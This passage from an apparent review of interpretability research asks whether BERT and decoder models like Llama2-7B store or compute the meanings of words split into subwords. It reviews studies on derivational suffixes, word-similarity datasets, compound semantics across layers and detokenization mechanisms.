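Here x is the new adjective, each wⱼ is a stored adjective that takes "-ness", and sim is how similar the two are in form. If the model counts word types, nⱼ is 1, so each word counts once however common it is. If the model counts tokens, nⱼ is the number of times the derivative of wⱼ occurs. The support for "-ity" is calculated the same way, and the model chooses the suffix with more support.

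Then they made up 50 adjectives for each group and compared each model's predictions with GPT-J's preferences. The table shows how often the two matched on the variable groups.

| Adjective ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | .658 | .662 | .622 | .688 |
| -ous | .657 | .613 | .610 | .703 |

Analogy over tokens, which counts every occurrence of a word, matched GPT-J best. For the made-up word "pepulative", the rules predict "-ity". Analogy over types, which counts each word once, predicts the same, since 88 similar words take "-ity" and only 27 take "-ness". But the close neighbor "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so analogy over tokens predicts "-ness". GPT-J also gives "-ness" the higher probability.

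Analogy's advantage over rules is modest. For "-ive", the difference between the token-based analogy and rule models isn't statistically significant, and even the best model fails to match GPT-J about 30% of the time. The result favors analogy over these particular rules, but most of the evidence for storage comes from real words.

*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* compares GPT-J's preferences between nouns derived from 48,995 adjectives with the nouns' frequencies in the Pile. GPT-J preferred the more common noun in 89.5% of cases. It did so for 84% of adjectives ending in "-ive", although only about 65% of their derivatives end in "-ity". The suffix alone can't explain that result, so GPT-J must have learned something about many of the individual words.

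The paper also tests whether GPT-J uses a rule for the regular groups. On the classic view, people who know the rule for past tenses store "rotate" but not "rotated", so the frequency of "rotated" should have no effect. The researchers took adjectives for which only one of the two possible nouns occurs in the Pile and measured how much higher a probability GPT-J assigned to that noun than to the alternative. If GPT-J used a rule to produce the noun, this difference should be the same for nouns that occur at most 10 times and nouns that occur more than 100 times. The difference was larger for the common nouns in every group and with every prompt, even for "-ish". Frequency had a greater effect where similar words took different suffixes (r² = .75).

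Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J stores derivatives in its weights and that its behavior does not involve rules. The evidence for storage is good, but the test does not show that rules play no part. A network could learn the general pattern that "-ish" takes "-ness" and also store each noun more strongly the more often it sees it, which would produce the same frequency effect. The test rules out only a network that applies a strict rule without storing the resulting nouns.

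The study doesn't show that a model has stored the meaning of "selfishness", which is a more important limitation for the question of BERT's word meanings. Preferring "selfishness" to "selfishity" shows that the model has learned which form exists, but it could still compute the meaning from "selfish" and "-ness". The study also measures only GPT-J's output, so it doesn't show which layers hold the stored forms.

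People seem to generalize differently. When 22 native speakers judged the made-up adjectives, analogy over types matched their majority choices best, at .760 for "-ive" and .640 for "-ous". GPT-J reached .632 and .503, and the newer GPT-4 only .440 and .400. People also find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they know its parts. Across 2,835 rare words, people rated those with recognizable parts as more familiar than those without, but GPT-J gave them no higher probability. This last comparison may be unfair, because GPT-J is trained to estimate how likely a word is to occur, and "precancellation" is unlikely. GPT-J could interpret the word from its parts and still give it a low probability.

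*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) also finds a difference between people and language models in syntax. People extended patterns based on grammatical form alone, while the models did so only where an analogy guided by meaning could give the same result. This fits the emphasis on analogy, although it concerns sentences and not derived words.

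### Between storage and computation

Some linguists reject the choice between storing a complex word and assembling it from parts. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) describes one such approach, the discriminative lexicon model, which uses simple networks to connect word forms with meanings. The model builds on a theory in which speakers rely on analogies between whole words and don't need access to their internal structure. For example, someone who knows the forms of the Latin noun "dominus" ("master") can work out those of "servus" ("slave") by analogy. In such models, the effects of word structure emerge from the statistics of the language, without separate routes for stored and computed words.

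BERT resembles these networks in one respect, since the same weights process every word. Hofmann and colleagues themselves remark in the 2021 paper that storage and computation form a continuum. A simple formula, with invented values, shows what this could mean:

meaning = (1 − s) · c + s · m, where s = f / (f + k)

The vector c is the meaning that the model would compute from the subwords, and m is the meaning that the word's own contexts support. The model relies more on m as the word's frequency f increases, and k sets how quickly this reliance grows. With k = 1,000, the weight s on m is 0 for "tribalize", .01 for a word with 10 occurrences, .72 for "finalize" and .87 for "mobilize". The model therefore shifts gradually from computing a word's meaning to recalling it as the word becomes more frequent.

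The formula also shows why "finalize" is a poor test of storage. Its parts are informative, so c and m are probably close, and the result would be nearly the same for any s. For "mobilize", c starts from "mob" and could be far from m. A fair test would freeze BERT's weights and compare frequent and rare words that its tokenizer splits equally badly. If the frequent words still end up near words of similar meaning and the rare ones don't, BERT must have learned something about those particular subword sequences.

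## At what depth does BERT assemble a word from its parts?

*The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content of Contextualized Word Representations* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) compares words that BERT's tokenizer splits with words it leaves whole, keeping the model's weights frozen. Most earlier tests of word similarity contain very few split words. In SimLex-999, which Bommasani and colleagues used, 96% of the pairs consist of two unsplit words. The finding that lower layers are best for judging similarity therefore rests mainly on unsplit words like "stabilize" and may not hold for split words like "finalize".

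### The SPLIT-SIM dataset

Garí Soler and colleagues built SPLIT-SIM, a set of about 100,000 pairs of English words. The pairs fall into four classes: nouns with one sense in WordNet, nouns with several, verbs with one, and verbs with several. In each class, BERT's tokenizer splits neither word in a third of the pairs, one word in another third, and both words in the rest.

The reference similarities come from WordNet instead of human raters. WordNet arranges senses in a hierarchy from general to specific, and the Wu–Palmer measure uses their depth in it:

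Similarity = 2 · depth(meeting point) / (depth of sense 1 + depth of sense 2)

The meeting point is the most specific category that includes both senses. Two senses at depth 10 that meet at depth 8 score 16/20, or .80, which is also the score for "accordion" and "guitar" in the dataset. If a word has several senses, the pair gets the highest score of any combination of senses. The measure is a rough substitute for human judgment. It correlates with people's ratings in SimLex-999 at .55 for nouns and .39 for verbs, so scores on SPLIT-SIM are not comparable with those from 2020.

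For each word, Garí Soler and colleagues collected ten web sentences containing its dictionary form and averaged the word's vectors across the sentences. They compared three ways of combining the subword vectors of a split word, a step known as pooling. The first takes a plain average. The second weights each subword by its share of the letters, so "final" would count for five eighths of "finalize" and "##ize" for three eighths. The third keeps only the longest subword.

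The plain average worked best overall. For pairs of single-sense nouns that are both split, its Spearman correlation (multiplied by 100) was 43, compared with 40 for the weighted average and 26 for the longest subword. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) may explain why such a simple method works. In most of the six newer models it examines, combining subwords resembles adding their vectors, and a sum has the same direction as an average.

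The next table shows BERT Base's scores with plain averaging. Each score comes from the best layer for that group of pairs. The balanced subset contains only words that occur about 180 to 5,600 times per billion words.

| Word class | Full set, neither split | Full set, one split | Full set, both split | Balanced, neither split | Balanced, one split | Balanced, both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
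| Single-sense nouns | 49 | 41 | 43 | 52 | 47 | 44 |
| Single-sense verbs | 43 | 33 | 41 | 53 | 39 | 42 |
| Many-sense nouns | 38 | 38 | 41 | 39 | 45 | 41 |
| Many-sense verbs | 37 | 34 | 33 | 46 | 39 | 39 |

Pairs with split words score lower in every class except many-sense nouns. Word frequency could explain this in the full set, where a typical unsplit single-sense noun is about 160 times as common as a typical noun from the pairs with two split words. In the balanced subset, the ratio is only about 4, and the gap between 52 and 44 remains. Garí Soler and colleagues also compared rarer and more common pairs of unsplit single-sense nouns, and both groups scored 52. For the other three classes, BERT's differences in the balanced subset are not statistically significant. Single-sense verbs, the class closest to "finalize", have fewer than 150 pairs in each column of that subset.

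In the full set, results are often worst for pairs with one split word. Garí Soler and colleagues attribute this partly to a difference in frequency between the two words. In the balanced subset, results for these pairs are mostly as good as or better than those for pairs with two split words.

Similarity values are also hard to compare between groups. Two split words tend to have a higher cosine than two unsplit words, even though the reference similarities have the same distribution, which matters when a program uses a fixed threshold. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, BERT was right for 70% of unsplit pairs but only 57% of split pairs, after balancing the two possible answers. The classifier had learned its threshold from unsplit pairs, and in the full data it recognized only 18 of the 97 split pairs whose meanings differed. The low accuracy on split pairs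 may therefore come partly from the threshold rather than from missing information about senses.

### Split words improve later

For three of the four classes, all but many-sense nouns, words that BERT splits score worse in the early layers than words it keeps whole. Their scores then improve faster with depth, while those of unsplit words stay more stable. The early gap is largest for words with a single sense. The best layer therefore usually depends on how many words in the pair BERT splits.

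This is the most direct evidence so far that BERT needs several layers to build a usable vector for a split word. Garí Soler and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of fragments. A fragment such as "##ize" appears in many words, so BERT needs more context to interpret it than it does for an unsplit word.

A comparison with CharacterBERT, a variant of BERT that builds one vector for each word from its letters and never splits words, supports this explanation. On the same pairs, its scores were much more stable across layers. If rare words just needed more processing than common ones, CharacterBERT should have shown a similar rise. The comparison is imperfect because part of CharacterBERT's training text was different, but ELECTRA and XLNet, which do split words, showed the same pattern as BERT.

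Many-sense nouns are an exception to the general pattern, because their unsplit words behave much like their split words from the first layers onward. Garí Soler and colleagues suspected that these unsplit nouns were unusually ambiguous, either because they had many senses or because they also served as fragments of other words. But both counts were higher for many-sense verbs, which follow the general pattern, so the exception remains unexplained.

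With split and unsplit pairs combined, BERT's best layer is 6 for single-sense nouns, 11 for single-sense verbs and 10 for both many-sense classes. Vulić and colleagues found peaks between layers 1 and 5. Two thirds of the SPLIT-SIM pairs contain a split word, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The combined figures need some care, though, because a layer's score can also rise if it brings the cosines of split and unsplit pairs into a similar range.

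### What this implies for "finalize"

If "finalize" behaves like a typical split verb, its vector represents its meaning poorly in the lowest layers and improves as "final", "##ize" and the rest of the sentence exchange information. The lower layers would then contribute to the word's meaning, but a higher layer would represent it best. That would contradict a simple reading of the claim that BERT keeps the meanings of frequent complex words in its lower layers.

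But most split words in SPLIT-SIM are far rarer than "finalize". In pairs of single-sense verbs that are both split, the verbs typically occur about 65 times per billion words, while "finalize" occurs about 1,000 times per billion words in Wikipedia. BERT may retrieve the meaning of "finalize" within a few layers but have to compute the meanings of the rarer verbs. An average over mostly rare words would hide this difference. The balanced subset covers the right range of frequencies, but its scores come only from the best layer.

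Even there, split nouns score lower, which suggests that whatever BERT has stored about them doesn't fully make up for the splitting. This limits the storage account, though the evidence concerns nouns in general, not derived verbs.

Each vector also averages a word's uses in ten sentences, so a rising curve can mean that BERT is joining the fragments, drawing on the surrounding sentence, or both. Garí Soler and colleagues also tested words without any sentence, after dividing each group into a rarer and a more common half. For single-sense nouns, removing the sentences lowered the scores for pairs of split words from 47 to 29 in the rarer half and from 42 to 28 in the more common half. The sentences evidently supply much of the information that makes these vectors useful.

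Isolated words offer a rough test of whether BERT stores the meanings of common split words. If it does, those words should score higher than rare split words even without a sentence. Among pairs of split words, the more common half scored higher for many-sense nouns (28 against 22) and many-sense verbs (27 against 19), but not for single-sense nouns (28 against 29). Common unsplit words also outscored rare ones, by 5 to 15 points, so the results don't clearly show a special store for common split words. They don't rule one out either, because each group had its own dividing line between rare and common.

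Scoring frequent and rare split words separately at each layer, both without a surrounding sentence, would be more informative. If only the frequent words scored as well as unsplit words by layer 3 or 4, the claim about the lower layers would have much stronger support.

### Does a correct split help?

Garí Soler and colleagues then asked whether it matters where the tokenizer splits a word. They used MorphoLex, a database of word parts, and counted a split as incorrect if it broke up a root. By this standard, BERT's tokenizer splits "saltshaker" incorrectly, into "salts", "##hak" and "##er", but splits "finalize" correctly because it keeps "final" intact.

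The table below compares pairs in which all the roots survive with pairs in which at least one doesn't. CharacterBERT is the control because it never receives the fragments, so any difference in its scores must come from the words themselves.

| Pairs | BERT, correct | BERT, incorrect | CharacterBERT, correct | CharacterBERT, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sense nouns, one split | 47 | 44 | 41 | 43 |
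| Single-sense nouns, both split | 35 | 40 | 38 | 43 |
| Many-sense nouns, one split | 39 | 36 | 27 | 31 |
| Many-sense nouns, both split | 52 | 38 | 36 | 41 |
| Many-sense verbs, one split | 34 | 35 | 28 | 26 |
| Many-sense verbs, both split | 48 | 32 | 54 | 30 |

Garí Soler and colleagues conclude that correct splits almost always give better vectors in the models that use subwords. The evidence for BERT itself is more mixed. The clearest support comes from many-sense nouns, where BERT scores 14 points higher with correct splits, although CharacterBERT scores slightly lower on the same pairs. BERT's 16-point advantage for many-sense verbs is weaker evidence. CharacterBERT, which doesn't split words, shows a 24-point advantage on the same verbs, so they are probably just easier to compare.

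The result reverses for single-sense nouns when both are split, with scores of 35 for correct splits and 40 for incorrect ones. CharacterBERT shows the same 5-point difference, which again suggests that the words are responsible. But the choice of words alone doesn't explain the reversal, because ELECTRA, which has the same tokenizer as BERT, scores 51 on the correct splits and 43 on the incorrect ones.

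Splitting a word into more subwords doesn't necessarily make its vector worse. For pairs of split single-sense nouns, BERT scored 37 when the two words had up to five subwords in total and 49 when they had more, even though the longer splits were more often incorrect. In a related test on words without prefixes or suffixes, leaving out the first subword usually did less harm than leaving out the last. This is surprising because the first subword is often the longest and is the only one not marked as a continuation.

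The FLOTA tokenizer is designed to improve BERT's splits without retraining the model. It picks out the longest vocabulary entries inside a word, up to a fixed number (three in this experiment), and drops any leftover letters. Its splits match real word parts more closely than BERT's own, and it had improved results in an earlier test of sorting texts by topic. On SPLIT-SIM, however, it lowered BERT's score in every group with split words. The score fell from 43 to 34 for pairs of split single-sense nouns, and from 33 to 16 for many-sense verbs.

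One reason is that FLOTA sometimes leaves out part of a word, which affected 10% to 21% of the pairs with split words, depending on the class. But scores also fell for pairs in which both words were complete, so missing letters can't be the only cause.

The other likely reason is that BERT wasn't trained on these splits. In the earlier test, researchers had trained the model further on the task, so it could adapt to the new input. They also used a vector for the whole text, where one oddly split word matters less. On SPLIT-SIM, the weights stayed fixed and each word was tested individually. The DelBERT experiment did involve further training, which may be why better splits helped there. A linguistically correct split can evidently hurt performance if the model was trained on a different one.

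### Compounds written with a space

Compounds let us study more closely how BERT combines parts, because each part is a word with its own meaning. In "flea market", "market" is the head, which usually names the kind of thing, and "flea" is the modifier. People can rate how much each part contributes to the compound's meaning.

Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *A Systematic Search for Compound Semantics in Pretrained BERT Architectures*, used 280 English compounds written with a space. People had rated how literal each compound and each of its parts is, from 0 to 5. For "flea market", the average rating was 0.38 for "flea", 4.71 for "market" and 1.52 for the compound. The researchers ran up to 1,000 web sentences per compound through BERT Base and tried 41,496 ways of turning its hidden states into a score, varying the layers, the number of sentences and the vectors to compare, among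 other things.

Layer 1 alone gave the best results for all three ratings, with correlations of .706 for the whole compound, .645 for the head and .553 for the modifier. Averaging or summing layers 9 to 12, a common choice in earlier work, gave a correlation of at most .248 for the whole compound.

The best method did not compare the compound with its parts. It compared the parts with the rest of the sentence, for example

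Score = cos(s, m) + cos(s, h) + cos(s, m) · cos(s, h)

where m is the vector of the modifier, h that of the head, and s the average vector of the other words. A sentence about a flea market may mention stalls and prices, which have more to do with markets than with fleas. The low similarity to "flea" then signals that the word isn't literal.

The way this measure works may favor early layers. It works only while the vector for "flea" still mainly reflects the insect. In higher layers, attention has mixed information about stalls and prices into that vector, so "flea" resembles its sentence whether or not it is used literally. The peak at layer 1 may therefore show where the parts are still separate enough to compare, rather than where BERT has finished combining them.

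When the same two researchers applied their approach to German compounds in 2025, early layers again gave the best results, with correlations of .332 for modifiers and .433 for heads. These compounds are single words in German, but the researchers kept BERT's tokenizer from splitting them into meaningless fragments.

### Compounds written as one word

Buijtelaar and Pezzelle (2023), in *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds*, reached the opposite result with 628 English compounds such as "handgun" and "milestone". They took the vector of each compound, compared it with the vectors of its two parts, which they had encoded separately, and tried to predict two human ratings. Meaning dominance, from 0 to 10, expresses whether the left or the right part matters more. Transparency, from 1 to 7, expresses how easily people can infer the meaning from the parts. If L and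 R are the compound's cosines with its left and right parts, the predictions are

Dominance = 5(R − L) + 5

Transparency = 6(L + R)/2 + 1

If "handgun" has a cosine of .40 with "hand" and .70 with "gun", its predicted dominance is 6.5, which leans toward "gun", and its predicted transparency is 4.3. People rated it 8.13 for dominance and 6.29 for transparency.

With vectors averaged over up to 100 Wikipedia sentences, BERT Base's correlation with the human ratings peaked at layer 10 for dominance (.563) and at layer 9 for transparency (.415). The paper's running text gives layers 9 and 8, apparently because its layer numbers there start at 0. GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, reached .541 and .304. For compounds presented without a sentence, the correlation for dominance still peaked late, at layer 11 (.375), but the correlation for transparency peaked at layer 5 (.316).

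The vector of a compound also reflects the order of its parts. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle reversed every compound, turning "wartime" into "timewar", and used the reversed vectors to predict the dominance ratings of the originals. For compounds presented without a surrounding sentence, the correlation fell from .39 to .11. If BERT had mixed the parts without regard to their roles, the correlation should have stayed about the same.

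In *The 'aftermath' of compounds*, Joshi (2025) returned to the same 628 compounds and reports that the results match those of 2023. The study gives no scores by layer, so it can't confirm or correct the late peaks. Unlike the formula it cites, its formula for dominance uses the absolute difference between the two cosines, so the prediction can never fall below 5 and can't identify compounds in which the left part dominates.

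Joshi found that human ratings of a compound's transparency correlate at .73 with separate ratings of how predictable its meaning is from its parts, but BERT's transparency scores correlate with those predictability ratings at only .10. BERT's scores also rise with a compound's frequency (.23), while the human transparency ratings don't (−.06). The similarity between a compound and its parts in BERT thus captures only some of what people mean by transparency.

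### Testing the tokenizer's role

*To Split or Not to Split* (Jenkins, Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on why these studies disagree. It compares cosines between German compounds and their heads with human ratings of 185 compounds. The standard German BERT splits "Zitronensaft" ("lemon juice") into "Zit", "##ronen", "##sa" and "##ft", none of which is a meaningful part. Another model received the two words "Zitrone" and "Saft" instead.

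| Layers | Standard splits | Compounds separated into words |
|---|---|---|
| First four | .288 | .313 |
| Middle four | .261 | .282 |
| Last four | .368 | .232 |

The standard model did best in the last four layers and the other model in the first four. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that a model with meaningful input needs less of the context that later layers add. This agrees with the SPLIT-SIM curves, where words split into fragments also took more layers to reach their best scores.

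However, the two models differ in more than their input. Jenkins and colleagues trained the second one from scratch on historical German texts, using about 1/24 as much text as the standard model saw. After further training on the same historical texts, the standard model still did best in its last four layers (.287), which makes the choice of text a less likely explanation. The closest control, a model trained from scratch on those texts without separating the compounds, produced no significant correlation at any depth.

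The measure also favors the second model. Its vector for "Zitronensaft" is the average of the vectors for "Zitrone" and "Saft", so comparing it with "Saft" partly compares a word with itself. The overlap is greatest in the early layers, before the surrounding text has changed the vectors much.

### The relation between the parts

People who read "kitchen chair" understand that the chair is in a kitchen, although neither word expresses this relation. In *How Is a "Kitchen Chair" like a "Farm Horse"?*, Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2024) tested whether BERT encodes such relations. They used 25 versions of BERT Base, trained from different starting weights, and 300 English compounds written with a space, which appeared in short sentences such as "It is a wood stove".

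The first test was whether compounds with the same relation between their words had more similar vectors than compounds with different relations. "Mountain breeze" and "kitchen breeze" both say where the breeze is, while "storm breeze" says when it occurs. In BERT and closely related models, vector similarity matched shared relations best in the early-middle layers, but the match was weak in every layer.

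For a smaller set of 60 compounds, 34 people had rated how well each of 18 possible relations fit each compound. Ormerod and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict these ratings. They left out two compounds at a time and counted a success if the two predictions matched the compounds' actual ratings better than they did with the ratings swapped. Guessing would succeed half the time. They then repeated the test with the two nouns in separate sentences, such as "It is a war" and "They are riots" for "war riots", and averaged the nouns' vectors.

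In every layer except the first, a probe predicted the relation between two nouns significantly better when BERT read them together than when it read them separately. BERT has therefore done some of the combining by layer 2, and the effect is still detectable in the top layer. The gain was small because the probe could already infer a lot from the separate nouns. A word like "mountain" often names a location, so the probe can guess the relation without knowing the other noun. Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models* that, in models that generate text, the relation was easiest to detect at the word after the compound.

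### Why the compound studies disagree

The next table sets the English and German results side by side.

| Study | Compounds | Input to BERT | What the score compares | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miletić and Schulte im Walde | English, with a space | Mostly two whole words | Parts with the sentence | 1 |
| Buijtelaar and Pezzelle | English, one word | BERT's own splits | Compound with separate parts | 9 and 10 |
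| Jenkins and colleagues | German, one word | BERT's own splits | Compound with separate head | Last four |
| Jenkins and colleagues | German, separated | Two words | Compound with separate head | First four |
| Ormerod and colleagues | English, with a space | Two words | Compounds with each other | Early-middle |

Spelling can directly affect BERT only through the tokenizer, since the model receives subwords, not spaces. "Flea market" uses the same rows of the embedding table as "flea" and "market" do elsewhere. The tokenizer splits "snowboard" into "snow" and "##board", and "##board" has a different row from the word "board". BERT has to learn that the two are related, and may need several layers to make their vectors similar. Spelling could also matter indirectly if English speakers tend to write certain kinds of compounds as one word, such as older or more familiar ones.

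Tokenization could explain every result in the table and the German results from 2025, where early layers did best once the tokenizer kept the parts intact. But it can't explain why Buijtelaar and Pezzelle's results for two ratings peaked six layers apart. Both sets of results came from the same compounds, split into the same subwords and presented without a sentence. Only the rating and the formula differed. Adding sentences then moved the peak for transparency from layer 5 to layer 9, again without changing the subwords.

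The two English studies' results probably differ in large part because they used different measures. Comparing a compound's parts with the sentence works best before the parts' representations take in the sentence's context, while comparing a compound with its parts requires BERT to have already built a representation of the compound's meaning. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle similarly suggest that their results peak in late layers because people judge a compound's parts with a specific interpretation in mind, and higher layers are better at separating senses.

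No study has yet changed the tokenization while keeping the model, the compounds and the measure the same. A researcher could do this with Buijtelaar and Pezzelle's materials by giving BERT each of the 628 compounds in two forms, such as "handgun" and "hand gun", in otherwise identical sentences, and computing the same two scores at every layer. If the scores peaked at earlier layers for the separated forms, the late peaks would be mainly an effect of the tokenizer. If the peaks stayed at layers 9 and 10, BERT would need that depth to relate a compound to its parts even when it receives the parts as whole words.

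## How do newer language models assemble split words?

Detokenization is the merging of a split word's subwords into one representation of the whole word. Researchers have studied it mostly in decoders, the type of model behind chatbots. A decoder has the same kinds of attention and feed-forward steps as BERT, but each subword can draw only on the subwords before it. If a decoder splits "finalize" into "final" and "ize", the hidden state of "final" is the same whether "ize" or "score" comes next, so only the hidden state of "ize" can represent the whole word.

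Decoders also have a different training task. BERT learns to predict a subword at its own position, while a decoder learns at every position to predict the next subword. When a decoder processes "finalize the plan", the hidden state of "ize" has to help predict "the", so information about what comes next may gradually displace information about "finalize".

Li and Subramani probed only the last subword of a split word, citing research on decoders. They did the same for BERT, where this reason is weaker because "final" can also take in information from the "##ize" that follows it.

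### Turning a hidden state back into a word

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied detokenization in four decoders, mainly Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They first tested whether Llama2-7B's hidden states distinguish words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling the subwords, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier labeled each test item as a word or nonword based on the four most similar hidden states in the training data.

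When the classifier used the last subword's hidden state to tell real words from nonwords, its accuracy was near chance in the first few layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. With the second-to-last subword, it reached only 61%, so the difference between words and nonwords appears mainly once the word is complete. The real words it mistook for nonwords were often rare, such as "Unitarianism".

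Kaplan and colleagues next tested whether the last subword's hidden state shows which word it belongs to. They took words that have their own vocabulary entry, split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats", and checked whether the hidden state of "ts" was closest to the embedding row for "cats". They also tried typos such as "develoment", which the tokenizer has to split.

Naturally split words have no row of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last subword's hidden state into a new prompt to repeat a word. They then checked whether the model wrote out the original word. The table shows the results for Llama2-7B.

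| Words | Test | Best layers | Recovered at best layer | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own entry, split artificially | Closest embedding row | About 15 | Over 80% | 93.2% |
| Own entry, misspelled | Closest embedding row | About 15 | About 40% | 66% |
| Naturally split | Repeating the word | 5–7 | 64% | 77.4% |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that most words become decodable after 3 to 5 layers and that some need up to 15, though the exact depth depends on the test. To match an embedding row, the hidden state has to return to the format of the input table. In the repetition test, all 32 layers process the inserted vector again, so they can finish any merging that the earlier layers left incomplete. The early peak therefore shows that the vector identifies the word by then, but the merging may still be unfinished.

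They see the results as evidence of an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. The 22.6% of naturally split words that the model never repeated correctly may be missing from it, which would fit the dual-route account.

But a failed repetition could also mean that the prompt did not retrieve information that the vector contained. A successful repetition doesn't show that the model has stored a meaning, because repeating "unhappiness" requires only enough information to reproduce the subwords "un", "h" and "appiness".

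*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) finds that models also merge subwords into larger fragments that are not whole words, which further complicates the idea of a word list. It describes the inner lexicon as compositional, with these fragments as intermediate steps toward the full word.

### What attention and the feed-forward step contribute

To see how the merging happens, Kaplan and colleagues compared 5,571 two-subword words with unsplit words. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), the last subword attended to the subword before it much more than an unsplit word attended to the word before it. From layer 3 to layer 17, the pattern reversed.

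Other researchers have found individual attention heads that specialize in joining subwords. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) reported one in a translation model, and *Information Flow Routes* (2024) found that such heads are among the most important in the bottom layers of a decoder. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) described a head in the decoder Pythia-2.8B that makes the last subword of a four-subword word attend most strongly to the first.

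Kaplan and colleagues then examined the feed-forward steps, which other researchers treat as memories. In about 70% of cases with misspelled words, the output of a feed-forward step at some layer matched the intended word's embedding row, usually a few layers before the hidden state did.

They also split derived and inflected words, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and canceled the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word. The cancellations affected about 5% of the layers but reduced the recovery rate from 85% to 18%, while canceling random outputs had almost no effect. The drop is partly due to the design, because the experiment removes outputs that point toward the row for "eating" and then measures closeness to that row.

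A second experiment, in which the model is asked for the capitals of countries, avoids this problem. Llama2-7B answered 95% correctly when the country's name was intact and 88% when it was split. Canceling random feed-forward outputs lowered accuracy on split names to 74%, and canceling those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. This is good evidence that the feed-forward steps help the model use a split name, and don't just make the name's vector resemble an embedding row.

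Kaplan and colleagues' work doesn't settle whether the model retrieves a stored entry for a word or computes one. They call the lexicon "soft" because a word's representation may combine several stored vectors and the model may store the same word in more than one layer.

The balance may also differ between models. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* compared whole-word vectors with the sums of two subword vectors. In Gemma 2 and Aya, the sums matched well even when the model had read each subword separately. In the Llama models, sums of separately read subwords matched only moderately at the embedding layer and hardly at all above it. When the Llama models had read the subwords together, the sums matched well in the middle layers. The paper suggests that Llama may rely more on memorization, but acknowledges that a nonlinear way of combining the parts could produce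 the same pattern.

### Word parts in GPT-2's first layer

These experiments depend on a choice of test words. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, instead examined the weights of the small 12-layer version of GPT-2 without running any text through it. They concentrated on the first layer's attention heads. Leaving out normalization and constant terms, a head's score for how strongly subword i should attend to an earlier subword j is

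score = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ

Here e is a subword's row in the embedding table, p is the vector for its position, and W combines the head's learned weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. One, eᵢWeⱼᵀ, depends only on the identities of the two subwords, and another, pᵢWpⱼᵀ, depends only on their positions. The other two each combine a subword with a position and have less influence.

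Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current subword as "iens" and computed the first part for all 50,257 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary. In one head, "sap" scored highest and "Al" second, which would form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head gave high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it also links the parts of names.

To check this more broadly, they tested whether each head gives higher scores to pairs that are often adjacent in web text. This head reached .88, where .50 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another head, which mostly favors a second copy of the same subword, reached only .40. The parts of the score that depend on position favor nearby subwords, so together they direct attention to subwords that are close and related.

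Unlike a probe's score, this analysis gives direct evidence that GPT-2's embedding table and lowest layer together store information about which subwords belong together. This association between forms, such as "sap" and "iens", is not the meaning of "sapiens", which the feed-forward steps or later layers may supply. The analysis also does not explain how the model avoids merging neighboring words that are already complete.

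BERT adds learned position vectors to its embedding rows in much the same way, so researchers could adapt the calculation to its first layer. They could rank all of BERT's vocabulary entries by their score with "##ize" and check how high "final" ranks. A high rank would show that BERT's lowest layer stores a link specific to the pair, though that link would still not be the meaning of "finalize".

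### The same two stages in twelve decoders

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the roles of attention and the feed-forward step more precisely. They ran each word through a model twice, once as a single vocabulary entry and once artificially split into subwords. They then computed the cosine between the hidden state of the whole word and that of the last subword, both taken near the top of the model. A high cosine means the model has rebuilt its usual representation of the word.

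The position of the split makes a large difference. When Llama2-7B received "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it predicted much the same next words as for the intact word, such as "technology". When it received "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Overall, the 20% of words with the highest cosines led to the same top prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the 20% with the lowest.

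Busigin and Pinter then built pairs of words that share one subword. "Po" + "or" gave a good representation of "poor", while "err" + "or" gave a bad one of "error". Because "or" is the same in both, the difference has to come from the first subword, and only attention can carry it across. They copied the attention output for "or" from the run on "poor" into the run on "error" and measured how far the final hidden state moved toward "poor". Across such pairs, copying this output at layer 2 closed 53% of the gap. (The paper counts from 0 and calls it layer 1.)

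Pairs such as "folder" and "food", which share "fo", make it possible to isolate the effect of the feed-forward step. For these pairs, copying the attention output at layer 2 closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on a signal from the earlier subword, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last one. In longer words, the middle subwords help relay the signal.

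Busigin and Pinter also argue against the idea that the feed-forward step looks up a discrete entry. They multiplied the step's output at layer 2 by factors from 0 to 4. The split word's cosine similarity to the intact word rose from .78 at 0 to .95 at 1, then declined, with no sudden jump.

This is weak evidence against retrieval, because adding more or less of any vector changes a cosine gradually, whether the model retrieved that vector or computed it. A better test would vary the signal going into the feed-forward step and see whether the step's output changes suddenly.

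They found the same two stages in all twelve decoders they tested, but at different depths. The next table gives the first layer (counting from 1) at which copying the last subword's whole hidden state closes at least 80% of the gap.

| How the model encodes position | Models | Two subwords | Three subwords | Four subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 2–4 | 3–6 | 6–7 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 6 | 11 | 18 |
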